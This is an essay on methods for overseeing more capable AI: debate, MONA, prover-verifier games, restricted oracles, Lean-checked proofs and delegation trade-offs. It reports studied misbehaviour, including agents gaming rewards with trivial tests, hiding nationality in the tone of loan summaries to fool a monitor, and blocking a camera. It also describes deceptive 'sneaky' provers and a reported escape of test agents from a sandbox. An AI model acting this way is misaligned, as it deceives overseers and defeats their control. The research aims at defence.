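Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules of debate so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks one and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. The prover gains reward in proportion to the estimator's error if it named the right direction, and loses reward in the same proportion if it didn't.

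Suppose one of ten smaller claims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one and says the estimate is too low, and a person judges the claim. The prover gains 0.1 if the claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average, the prover gains nothing by hiding a flaw that neither side can find.

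Under the theorem, an honest prover whose argument meets two conditions given below can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) against any estimator, where *d* is the depth of the argument and ρ measures its fragility. Rewards grow from round to round and a person judges the last claim, so an estimator that keeps lying eventually loses more than it gained. The theorem also shows that for any fixed prover, honest or not, some estimator can hold the prover's average payoff to about 1/ρ^(*d*+1) times the fraction of the prover's answers that are right, plus a small error η. This estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover.

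One condition is that the honest prover can answer every smaller question that might come up, which an expert with only a well-trained intuition can't do. The other is *stability*, which means that if each smaller answer has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong. When two thirds of the studies of a drug say it works, the claim that most of them do is fairly stable, with ρ = 4. A conclusion that needs all ten of its supporting claims has ρ = 10. At a depth of three, the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and 1/10,000 for ρ = 10, so fragile arguments leave very little reward to train on. The estimator's computation also contains a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* smaller claims per step, which is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten.

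Brown-Cohen and colleagues fairly say that their method mitigates the problem. If a true claim has only fragile arguments, the prover loses, because the method can't distinguish those arguments from false ones. The judge then isn't misled, but doesn't get a correct answer either. The guarantee that limits dishonest provers is also an average over many questions, so an overseer can't rely on it to prevent one catastrophic proposal in a million. It assumes that people judge the smallest claims correctly, and that training finds the strategies that exist according to the theorem. In 2026 the researchers corrected an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

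### Flaws that suit the overseer

An overseer is more likely to misjudge some proposals than others, even among those she can understand, and the agent chooses which ones she sees. Suppose a city official catches 90% of flawed memos in a test with randomly chosen flaws. An agent that can predict which flaws she will miss submits only memos with those flaws, and all of them get past her despite her test score.

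The agent can mislead her without intending to. Suppose she is quick to spot bad arithmetic but seldom asks who was left out of a survey. She sends back memos with wrong sums but approves ones with unrepresentative samples. An agent that learns from her approvals will get its sums right, but her approvals won't train it to improve its samples. She can follow every memo it writes, and as its arithmetic improves, she will probably trust it more.

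An acceptance threshold doesn't help here, because she overrates the memos that exploit her weakness. Picking at random among the better drafts, as a quantilizer does, helps somewhat, because it limits how much more common the flaws she would miss can be than they are in ordinary drafts. She could also ask a colleague with different habits to read the memos. If each of them independently misses one flaw in ten, they both miss only one in a hundred, but an agent that learns from their joint approval will look for the flaws they both miss.

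## Systems restricted to what people or weaker systems can follow

An overseer who judges finished proposals always lags behind an agent that learns from her approvals. Developers can intervene earlier by building the agent so that she can follow whatever reaches her, or a weaker program can check it for her. Researchers have tried this on computer programs, loan decisions, school mathematics and chess. Since October 2026, mathematicians have also faced a very large, unplanned case.

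### Rewarding one step at a time

Developers train many agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which the agent tries things, gets a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The agent usually learns to maximize the total reward over a whole task, so it may take an early step only because of what that step makes possible later. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, made a move in one game that baffled top players, who later recognized it as brilliant. But an agent can also learn to take early steps that make the measurement of its later steps unreliable.

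In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed a training method that removes the reward for such long games. At each step, the agent is trained only on that step's score, which is the immediate reward plus the overseer's approval. The approval is her estimate of how much the step helps with the rest of the task, made without waiting to see what happens. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to her in advance.

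Suppose an AI system is learning to run a bakery's heating. It first decides where to put a temperature sensor and then tunes the boiler. The owner scores the placement, and a program scores the tuning by comparing the gas used with the sensor's reading.

| First step | Owner's approval | Score for the tuning that follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor in the middle of the room | 1.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
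| Sensor beside the oven | 0.8 | 9.0 | 9.8 |

With ordinary training, the system puts the sensor beside the oven, where the room seems warm however little gas the boiler burns. With MONA, only the owner's approvals count at the first step, so the system chooses the middle of the room. She saw less reason to put the sensor by the oven, but she hadn't detected a trick. She would have missed out on a brilliant placement in the same way if she couldn't see why it was good.

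Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained like this has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, for example by misleading the person who gives it. It may also pursue aims it picked up elsewhere in training, whether or not MONA rewards them.

### Three tests

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three artificial settings. Both agents got the same rewards and differed only in how many steps they added them up over.

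In the first setting, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. Its reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The agent trained with MONA earned less reward and wrote better programs. (The researchers had told the model to play a bad programmer, because it was already too good at such problems to improve much. They think this changed its learning in subtle ways.)

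In the second setting, the agent rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide on the loan. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary agent rarely triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than it could have without using nationality.

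The agent had hidden the nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an English teacher with identical finances, it called the margin extremely low and in need of careful consideration. The agent trained with MONA scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application barely affected its results.

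The monitor seems to have mattered less than one might expect. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed its penalty, rewarding mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agent still left nationality out of the text and hid it in the tone. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

The third setting is a grid with two blocks and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each block it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the task when it records a block going in. An agent that plans far enough ahead uses one block to obstruct the camera and then pushes both into the hole, for nearly twice the intended reward. The one-step agent didn't learn to do this. Farquhar and colleagues also tried planning horizons in between. Longer horizons made the agent more likely to obstruct the camera, but when the researchers added noise to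 the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, at least one horizon gave good results without the agent obstructing the camera.

In all these settings, the strategies that the overseer would have missed were bad or forbidden. None of the settings contained an excellent plan that was impossible to foresee, so they show what MONA can prevent but not its most important possible drawback, which is missing such plans. Farquhar and colleagues expect that a MONA agent would have found AlphaGo's surprising move difficult, if not impossible, to learn.

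### Where the approval comes from

MONA protects the overseer only if her approval doesn't depend on results. To show this, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the outcome as the approval for the summary. The agent again learned to write summaries whose tone led the fixed copy to decide by nationality.

An overseer can form her approval in several other ways. The safest is to ask whether the step would help her complete the task herself, but this limits the agent to plans she could carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that she will often do better by estimating how useful the step is to the agent, without watching what it does next. She could also consult a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, where people bet on the result. But traders might notice that a loan summary hints at nationality and bet on a high score, which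 would lead her to reward the trick without knowing it was there.

MONA also doesn't prevent harm within a single step. In the programming test, the agent could still have cheated by copying the expected outputs into its program. An agent needs only one step to tell a user what he wants to hear. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate, and nobody knows how small that would be for an agent far more capable than the overseer.

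The idea of training on approval is older. In 2014, Christiano described *approval-directed agents*, defined in *Abstract approval-direction* as agents that choose the action their operator would rate most highly on reflection. The usual alternative is an agent that pursues a goal, and *Approval directed agents* begins from the worry that machines as smart as people might shape the future around goals of their own. Christiano also thought that judging actions is easier for an overseer than judging outcomes, which might require her to evaluate the whole future. One attraction, according to *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, is that such an AI wouldn't lie to its supervisors, because they wouldn't want it to.

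Much of that appeal comes from the words "on reflection". MONA turns the idea into a testable training method, but it trains on the approval an overseer actually gives, even when she is mistaken.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because the risks were still limited and developers could probably detect and fix bad behavior before it caused catastrophic harm. That judgment looks less secure since July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing a test broke out of their closed environment and breached Hugging Face's systems, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026).

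### Solutions that a weaker model can check

*Legibility* is how easily a given overseer can follow and check a proposal. A *prover-verifier game* trains for it directly by having a strong model write for a weaker one that checks for mistakes. MONA doesn't train for legibility directly, since an overseer can approve of a step for any reason.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, played this game at OpenAI with grade-school math problems. The prover writes a solution, and a smaller model, the verifier, estimates how likely it is to be correct. In each round, the researchers first trained the verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, then trained the prover in two roles. The "helpful" prover earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that did. The helpful prover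 still earned more for a correct solution the verifier doubted than for any incorrect one. The next round's verifier then trained on the new solutions as well.

Over successive rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover solved more problems. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though the training used a small model's judgments, not theirs. But they got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, because its errors became subtler. The method therefore also produces a model skilled at deception, which the developer needs to train the verifier but then has to keep out of use.

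A prover trained only to get the right answer solved more problems than the helpful prover, but people found its solutions harder to judge. Kirchner and colleagues call this trade-off a *legibility tax*. The helpful prover was still more accurate than the starting model.

Whether legibility is worth the lost accuracy depends on how much harm mistakes do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one prover is right 90% of the time but writes so tersely that the overseer accepts everything. A more legible prover is right 80% of the time, and the overseer judges 95% of its solutions correctly. Out of every 100 solutions from each, she accepts 90 right and 10 wrong from the terse prover, and 76 right and 1 wrong from the legible one. The legible prover is the better choice if accepting a wrong answer does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as accepting a right one does good.

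The experiment was easier than real oversight in one important respect, because Kirchner and colleagues had the correct answer to every problem and used it to reward both models. Later work, such as prover-estimator debate, is meant to function without known answers. The verifier also trained only against provers from one family of models, so it might fail against a stronger prover. A solution that is easy to check may still reveal nothing about how the model found it.

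### Partners and pupils in chess

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) studies chess, where anyone can see who won, using games in which a strong engine and a much weaker one play on the same side. People play such variants too. In "hand and brain", one partner names the kind of piece to move and the other chooses the move.

Chess engines built to find the best moves turned out to be poor partners for weaker players. Engines built with three new methods to allow for a weaker partner did better in team games than an engine based on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, even though they were weaker at ordinary chess.

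For example, suppose a brilliant move gains two pawns if the partner finds the only good follow-up and loses three pawns otherwise, while a plain move gains half a pawn whatever the partner does. With a partner who finds the follow-up 30% of the time, the brilliant move is worth 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.5 pawns on average. It beats the plain move only if the partner finds the follow-up more than 70% of the time.

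An overseer who has to carry out a proposal herself is in the weaker partner's position. If the bakery owner has to run the boiler between the engineer's visits, settings she can maintain may serve her better than ones that are ideal only when he runs it. But the weaker partners in the study were engines, so the result may not hold for people. Both partners were also playing to win, so these games don't test whether the weaker one would notice if its partner were trying to lose.

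Teaching people what a stronger system knows can also narrow the gap between them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero that may go beyond what people knew. They kept the concepts that proved teachable and showed positions illustrating them to four top grandmasters, who then got better at solving such positions.

This is good evidence that people can learn some of what AlphaZero knows, but four players are too few to show how much, or how well weaker players would do. Solving a position chosen to illustrate a concept is also easier than noticing during a game that the concept applies. The grandmasters never saw the concepts that had failed the teachability test, so their results don't show whether a player restricted to the teachable concepts would lose a little of AlphaZero's strength or most of it.

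### Answers from a short list

An overseer can also restrict the form of an answer. In AI safety, an *oracle* is a system that may only answer questions. This limits what it can do directly, but its answers can still persuade a reader to act for it, for example by releasing it.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) presents two designs meant to give useful answers without manipulating anyone, even under pessimistic assumptions. One of them, the *counterfactual oracle*, chooses its answer as if nobody would ever read it. A developer could arrange this by sealing a few answers at random, scoring only those against what later happens, and letting people read the rest. Persuading a reader would then never raise the oracle's score. But the oracle could answer only questions that events will eventually settle, such as what gas will cost next month.

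A *low-bandwidth oracle* can convey only a limited amount of information, for instance because it must pick its answer from a short list. A choice among *n* answers conveys at most log₂ *n* bits, so a list of 100 allows fewer than seven bits, less than it takes to specify two letters of the alphabet.

Suppose the bakery owner lists 100 boiler settings that she knows to be harmless, and the value of each to her is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. On average, she gets 0.50 if she picks a setting at random, 0.99 if an oracle that knows the values and wants to help picks for her, and 0.01 if the oracle is hostile. The hostile oracle wastes her question, but the setting it picks won't rot her roof.

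This protection depends entirely on the list. The owner has to know that every setting on it is tolerable, and the oracle can never offer her an idea she hasn't already had. The limit also weakens as she asks more questions. If the oracle coordinates its answers across a thousand such questions, it can send about 6,600 bits, enough for a message of 800 characters. Scoring each answer separately, much as MONA scores each step, is meant to remove any incentive to coordinate them.

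### An oracle that outputs only proofs

Yudkowsky took restriction to an extreme in a thought experiment. Alice believes that an AI that only answers questions would be safe, and Bob looks for flaws. She imagines sealing the AI in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, and he replies that it can manipulate whoever reads its answers. When she limits the answers to a few bits, he points out that their timing also carries information. She then suggests asking only which of two policies is better, and he warns that the AI could still steer the future towards a hostile successor.

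Finally, Alice allows the AI to output only proofs of theorems that people have chosen in advance, using the standard axioms of set theory. A program checks each proof and reports only whether it is valid, and then thermite destroys the program. Bob agrees that this might work, but says the AI is now useless because people rarely know exactly which theorem they need. He estimates that it would have advanced MIRI's research by a week or perhaps a month, since most of the work there goes into thinking of theorems. Alice objects that it could do more for mathematics than people could in two hundred years. She then suggests letting it propose theorems too, and Bob worries again, because it could use its suggestions to influence how people build future AI systems.

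*Provably safe systems* (2023) is more hopeful about proofs and proposes that people demand a safety proof for every action that an inscrutable AI recommends. Proofs are easy to check, and their validity doesn't depend on the AI's goals. But like any certificate, a proof covers only the harms in its specification, so somebody still has to model the relevant part of the world precisely and state what must not happen.

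### Seven hundred manuscripts

AI systems can now produce proofs in bulk, though without any of Alice's precautions. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they cover 372 families of related results and came from a trial on roughly 4,000 problems. The average result used as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro reasoning. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI chose which results were significant enough to publish, so these figures don't give the model's success rate.

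Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the manuscripts' main results came with proofs written for Lean, a proof assistant.

The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated a central argument and a construction that two of the papers used, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to the company, an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits experts.

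When a result has no Lean proof, people have to read the argument, and few are qualified to do so. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Infobae reports that he found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them. A colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his favorite problems.

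An earlier trial shows that the developer can also misjudge unchecked proofs. In February 2026, OpenAI attempted all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge set by leading mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warns that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review. After hearing from experts, the company thought at least five of its attempts were likely correct, but Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that an attempt it had been confident about was wrong.

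### What a checked proof settles

If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions in the file, so readers don't have to trust the system that wrote the proof or the company that ran the system. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI says that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent, and Sutherland considers such claims unverified until others can use the model. Lean's check of a proof doesn't depend on whether those claims are true.

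But most readers will read a paper and not the Lean code, and the two can differ. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a simple theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. They gave a chatbot a wrong proof, which factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. (At *x* = 0, the expression equals 1, but those factors give −1.) The chatbot used the correct factors instead, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result, although the written proof was still wrong.

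They also found mismatches in a much more important proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. The paper claims to control a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, but the Lean code uses five, so it proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the code reaches a different bound by a different argument.

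Bastounis and colleagues claim that the Lean code doesn't show the paper to be right, not that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch is harmless for someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who uses an intermediate result from the paper may be relying on something nobody has checked. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that guaranteeing a faithful translation is harder in general than solving the halting problem. Their argument is about a method that must work for every text, so we can't infer from it how often ordinary translations go wrong.

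A formal proof also doesn't establish that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results from its Astra model, all with Lean proofs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. Mathematicians later found that one of them was less novel than it had first appeared, and Scientific American reports that its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

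Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the problems in the October manuscripts, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI didn't respond to a question about this, according to Infobae. If the mathematicians are right, the release doesn't meet the condition that made Bob accept Alice's design, which was that people choose the theorems in advance.

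Understanding a proof takes far longer than checking it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model needed about 88 hours to develop its Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it. Mathematicians were still trying to follow the working about two months after its release. In late October, OpenAI announced a proof of part of another famous problem, about the Yang–Mills theory that underlies particle physics. It has kept the 1,147 pages private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with them. Hindustan Times reports that the committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

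### Comparing the costs

| Restriction | What the overseer gains | What she gives up | How people measure the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONA | No multi-step cheating in three tests | Good plans that she can't foresee | Reward in training, which also counts successful cheating |
| Prover-verifier game | Solutions that people judge more accurately | Some correct solutions | Share of school math problems solved |
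| Skill-compatible chess engine | Better results with a weak partner | Strength at ordinary chess | Results of games |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | No answer worse than the worst on her list | Every idea that isn't on the list | Bits per answer, which don't measure value |
| Lean proofs only | No false formal theorems | Questions that nobody can state formally | Share of results without a proof |

The performance losses from these methods can't be meaningfully ranked, because a lost chess game and an unsolved math problem have no common unit. Even for a single method, the size of the loss depends on what people compare it with. MONA lowered the programming agent's reward but improved its results on independent tests. In the October release, rejecting everything without a Lean proof would remove more than half of the main results, but Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or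 fixable.

The overseer could measure every loss by how much value she loses, but that would depend on the work she is doing. A false proof in a puzzle column embarrasses the editor, while a false proof that a train's brakes are safe may kill people. She would also have to estimate the value of proposals she never received, such as the boiler setting that wasn't on her list or the plan that MONA never rewarded.

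A fairer comparison would apply each restriction in turn to the same agent on the same task and count the good and bad proposals that an overseer accepts. Researchers could run it only on tasks with known answers, but an overseer most needs these methods for work that nobody else can judge.

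## When the proposals that remain are poor

With both limits in place, the bakery's engineer proposes insulating the pipes. This gains the owner 2, when he could have gained her 9 by carefully retuning the boiler and ventilation. Her roof stays dry, but she loses most of the benefit she hired him for. Whether the limits were worth it depends on why his proposal is poor, what she would do without him, and how dangerous the better ideas were.

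### Three reasons for a poor proposal

The drawback of restriction is that her rules may exclude the best proposal. When only the restriction is in place, the engineer thinks of the careful retuning, but she can't follow it, so he offers the new baking schedule, which is worth 5.

Throttling may leave the agent unable to find the best proposal. An engineer of capability 5 never thinks of the baking schedule, even though the owner would have understood it.

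The agent may also know of a better permitted proposal and offer a bad one instead, even the worst she allows. At capability 5 and with no restriction, the engineer knows that treating the water would leave her 3 better off, but he sells her a pump that leaves her 2 worse off. His bias causes this, and neither remedy removes it. With a restriction, though, the result can be no worse than the worst permitted proposal.

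Throttling also helps here because a weaker agent is worse at finding the best and worst options. With the owner's list of 100 harmless boiler settings, a fully informed oracle gets her 0.99 if it is helpful and 0.01 if it is hostile. If it can assess only ten settings, picked at random, a helpful one gets her 0.91 and a hostile one 0.09. Both results are closer to the 0.50 she would get by choosing at random.

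The owner can't easily tell from a poor proposal what made it poor, but she can investigate by changing one thing at a time. If she pays a second engineer to explain the first one's plans and better ones appear, her own lack of understanding was the obstacle. If a more able engineer does better under the same rules, the ceiling on ability was too low. If she wrongly blames the ceiling for the needless pump and raises it from 5 to 9, she gets the rotten roof.

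How strict the rule should be also depends on her fallback if she rejects every proposal. While the old boiler works, a replacement that leaves her 2 worse off is a bad deal, and a rule strict enough to exclude it is sensible. If the boiler has failed in winter and a cold bakery would leave her 20 worse off, the same replacement leaves her 18 better off than having no heat, and excluding it would do her serious harm. She could reduce that harm by improving her fallback, for example by keeping a few electric heaters in the cellar.

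### Accuracy, values and reach

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when an agent is aligned enough to use, given what it can do. They consider how accurate its beliefs are, how closely its values match the overseer's, and how far its reach extends. In these terms, throttling and restriction both leave the agent's values unchanged. Throttling lowers its accuracy and reach, while restriction removes part of its reach without affecting its accuracy.

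They begin with an overseer who would let the agent make any decision at all. If the two share the same values, an earlier theorem by Dorst and colleagues says that she must *totally trust* its beliefs. For every quantity *X* and every number *t*, learning that the agent expects *X* to be at least *t* must lead her to expect at least *t* as well:

E[*X* | the agent expects *X* ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*.

If their values may differ, the condition is stricter, because she would have to agree with the agent's preferences between any two acts once she knew its beliefs and values. The proof shows that a single disagreement breaks the condition. Suppose that, knowing the agent's beliefs and values, she prefers act *a* and the agent prefers act *b*. Herrmann and colleagues construct a decision between two options that differ only in situations where the agent has those beliefs and values. In those situations,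 one option amounts to *a* and the other to *b*. The agent picks the one that amounts to *b*, so she does better by choosing for herself.

An engineer therefore fails the test even if he differs from the owner only in preferring the more expensive of two identical pumps. Nearly every human employee would fail it too. The theorem is a good reason not to give an AI system authority over everything, but it is little help in deciding whether to let one tune a boiler.

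Delegating particular kinds of decision takes much less agreement. In an example from the paper, the overseer will be offered a bet on rain at a price she doesn't yet know. The bet pays 1 if it rains, and she thinks the chance of rain is 50%. Her agent will forecast either 60% or 40%, but she believes it is far too cautious, so that 60% means certain rain and 40% means none. At a price of 0.50, she expects the agent to bet only when it will rain, which would earn her 0.25 on average, while betting on her own judgment would earn her nothing on average. At 0.90, the agent refuses the bet even when its forecast is 60%. She would want to take the bet if she knew that forecast, but without the agent she would have refused too. Whatever the price, she expects to do no worse by delegating this bet, even though she would sometimes disagree with the agent's choice if she knew its forecast.

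The agent in that example has the right values but the wrong beliefs. An agent with somewhat different values can be worth using for a similar reason, if its mistakes would harm the overseer less than her own would, averaged over the decisions she expects to come up. People hire financial advisers on this basis, although they would rather not pay the fees.

An agent's reach affects which decisions it faces. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same values and beliefs, and each opens a box unless its average payoff is negative. Bob can reach two boxes that Alice can't.

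| Box | Equally likely payoffs | Average | Decision | Within reach of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2.0 | Open | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0.0 | Open | Both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.7 | Leave shut | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Open | Bob |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | Open | Bob |

Herrmann and colleagues score Alice and Bob by the average loss from mistakes minus the average gain from good decisions, so lower is better. If each box within reach is equally likely to come up, Alice scores −0.11 and Bob −1.57, so she should delegate to him. They add that she should do so even if he charges a fee, provided it is smaller than his advantage.

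The score overstates how large that fee can be because it counts missed winnings as a cost. Bob's advantage is 1.46 a box by the score, but only 1.23 in actual winnings (he averages 1.90 a box and Alice 0.67). If Bob charged 1.40 a box, he would still have the better score, but Alice would have more money if she opened her own boxes.

An agent's greater reach can make delegation worthwhile even if the agent is hostile. If the worst of Bob's options is better for Alice than the best of hers, she gains by delegating to him even if he is trying to minimize her payoff. An overseer can create this situation deliberately by permitting only proposals that are better than the fallback. But reach can also do harm. If Bob can also get at a box that always loses 20, he will open it if he is hostile, though not if he shares Alice's values. Even an agent with perfect values may do worse than its overseer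 would if its abilities lead it into harder situations, such as high-stakes negotiations between automated systems.

The framework specifies what an overseer should compare, but she still has to find probabilities for the agent's beliefs and values and for the problems it will face. It also assumes that she and the agent both perfectly maximize expected value, which Herrmann and colleagues admit is rarely true.

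### Weighing a safe gain against a risky one

In *Aligned with Whom*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) observe that an agent needs enough freedom to use its greater ability, but that this freedom creates a problem when its aims differ from the overseer's. The following hypothetical comparison puts numbers on the benefit and the harm.

Acting alone, an overseer gets 10. A restricted agent gets her 30, but with a 1% chance that she loses 1,000 instead. An unrestricted agent gets her 100, with a chance *p* of the same loss. On average, the restricted agent is worth

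0.99 × 30 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 19.7,

and the unrestricted one is worth 100 − 1,100*p*. The unrestricted agent is therefore the better choice only if *p* is below about 7.3%.

| Possible loss | Value of acting alone | Value of the restricted agent | Unrestricted agent is best if *p* is below | Best choice otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 28.7 | 35.7% | Restricted agent |
| 1,000 | 10 | 19.7 | 7.3% | Restricted agent |
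| 1,000 | 50 | 19.7 | 4.5% | Act alone |
| 10,000 | 10 | −70.3 | 0.9% | Act alone |
| 10,000 | −100 | −70.3 | 1.7% | Restricted agent |

With a possible loss of 10,000, even the restricted agent is too dangerous for an overseer who can get 10 by herself. She should use the unrestricted agent only if it is safer than the restricted one, which is unlikely. If she would lose 100 by acting alone, the restricted agent becomes worth using again, because she expects to lose less with it. A surgeon may be right to try a risky operation on a dying patient for the same reason. As the possible loss grows further, the gains stop mattering, and when choosing between the agents she should take the one less likely to cause the loss.

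The average payoff on a single task is a poor guide if a loss would also end all later payoffs. Suppose the overseer has 100 tasks, each with the payoffs in the table's second row, and gets nothing more after the first loss. If *p* is 5%, the unrestricted agent is worth 45 on a single task, more than twice as much as the restricted one. Over all 100 tasks, it is worth about 890, compared with 1,000 for acting alone and about 1,250 for the restricted agent. The highest risk at which the unrestricted agent is the best choice falls from 7.3% for a single task to about 4.2% for all 100.

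She also has to find out what *p* is. If *p* were 7.3%, the chance of 40 trials in a row without a loss would be less than 5%, so 40 clean trials are fairly good evidence that it is lower. If the possible loss were 100, seven clean trials would be enough for the corresponding threshold, but if it were 10,000, she would need about 335. She therefore needs more trials when the possible loss is larger, which is also when a failure in any of them would do more harm.

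Herrmann and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about learning by trial and error. They simulated an overseer who repeatedly chooses whether to delegate and shifts towards the choice that has produced higher payoffs. She reliably settled on the right policy when payoffs varied little. A rare, enormous loss makes payoffs vary widely, and the researchers recommend calculating rather than experimenting when the stakes are high.

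### Whether safe work is too weak to matter

Some people think these comparisons leave out the most important loss, the harm done by someone else's AI. In his list for MIRI, Yudkowsky points out that a sponge is very safe, but building one doesn't stop a less careful developer from destroying the world six months later. He thinks somebody has to use AI for a task large enough to prevent that. As with the AI that was meant to persuade politicians, he argues that any AI capable enough for this task would be too capable to be safe.

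The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, is more hopeful about AI systems in a "sweet spot" of capability, which can't overpower humanity, given people's countermeasures, but can still greatly improve people's ability to cope with what comes next. The schemes open to such systems are more limited, and if people could detect all of them, the hardest problem of oversight would disappear. But he warns that an AI's abilities are likely to be uneven, so one at human level overall may still think of schemes that people can't recognize.

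In another essay, Carlsmith describes several acceptable outcomes short of full success. People might build a very capable agent but use it only for a limited range of work, such as mathematical research, and leave the rest to people or weaker AI systems. They might also give up many of the benefits to stay safe, which he calls "costly non-failure" and would accept if necessary. He adds that such an outcome may not last, because other developers could still lose control of their own systems.

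He most values benefits that make the next step safer. AI systems might help people design safer successors, coordinate with rivals, or find out that further progress isn't safe yet. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* argues for directing leading AI systems towards such tasks. This directly answers the sponge objection, because many modest contributions might achieve what no single safe act could. Yudkowsky could reply that these contributions must also achieve it before a careless rival catches up.

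In an invented example of the plan, an overseer has 100 tasks, and this time a loss of 1,000 doesn't end the work. The unrestricted agent has a 10% chance of causing that loss on each task, which makes it worth −10 per task on average, so she uses the restricted agent throughout and expects 1,970. She could instead have the restricted agent spend the first 20 tasks on safety research. This earns nothing directly and still carries the 1% risk on each task, so she loses 200 on average. If the research cuts the unrestricted agent's risk to 5%, she can use that agent for the other 80 tasks and expects 3,400 in total. If the research is worthless but convinces her, she lifts the restriction anyway and expects −1,000. She should try this only if convincing research has more than about a two-in-three chance of being sound.

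The plan depends heavily on whether the overseer can tell good safety research from bad. A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research* doubts that people can judge safety research as well as they can judge progress in capability. People can eventually tell from revenue or chip production whether an AI has become more capable, but they have to judge its alignment themselves, and they may be wrong. Developers can also retry a failed attempt to improve capability, whereas an alignment failure might be final. If the reader is right, limited agents will help developers raise capability ceilings faster than they help overseers cope with the results.

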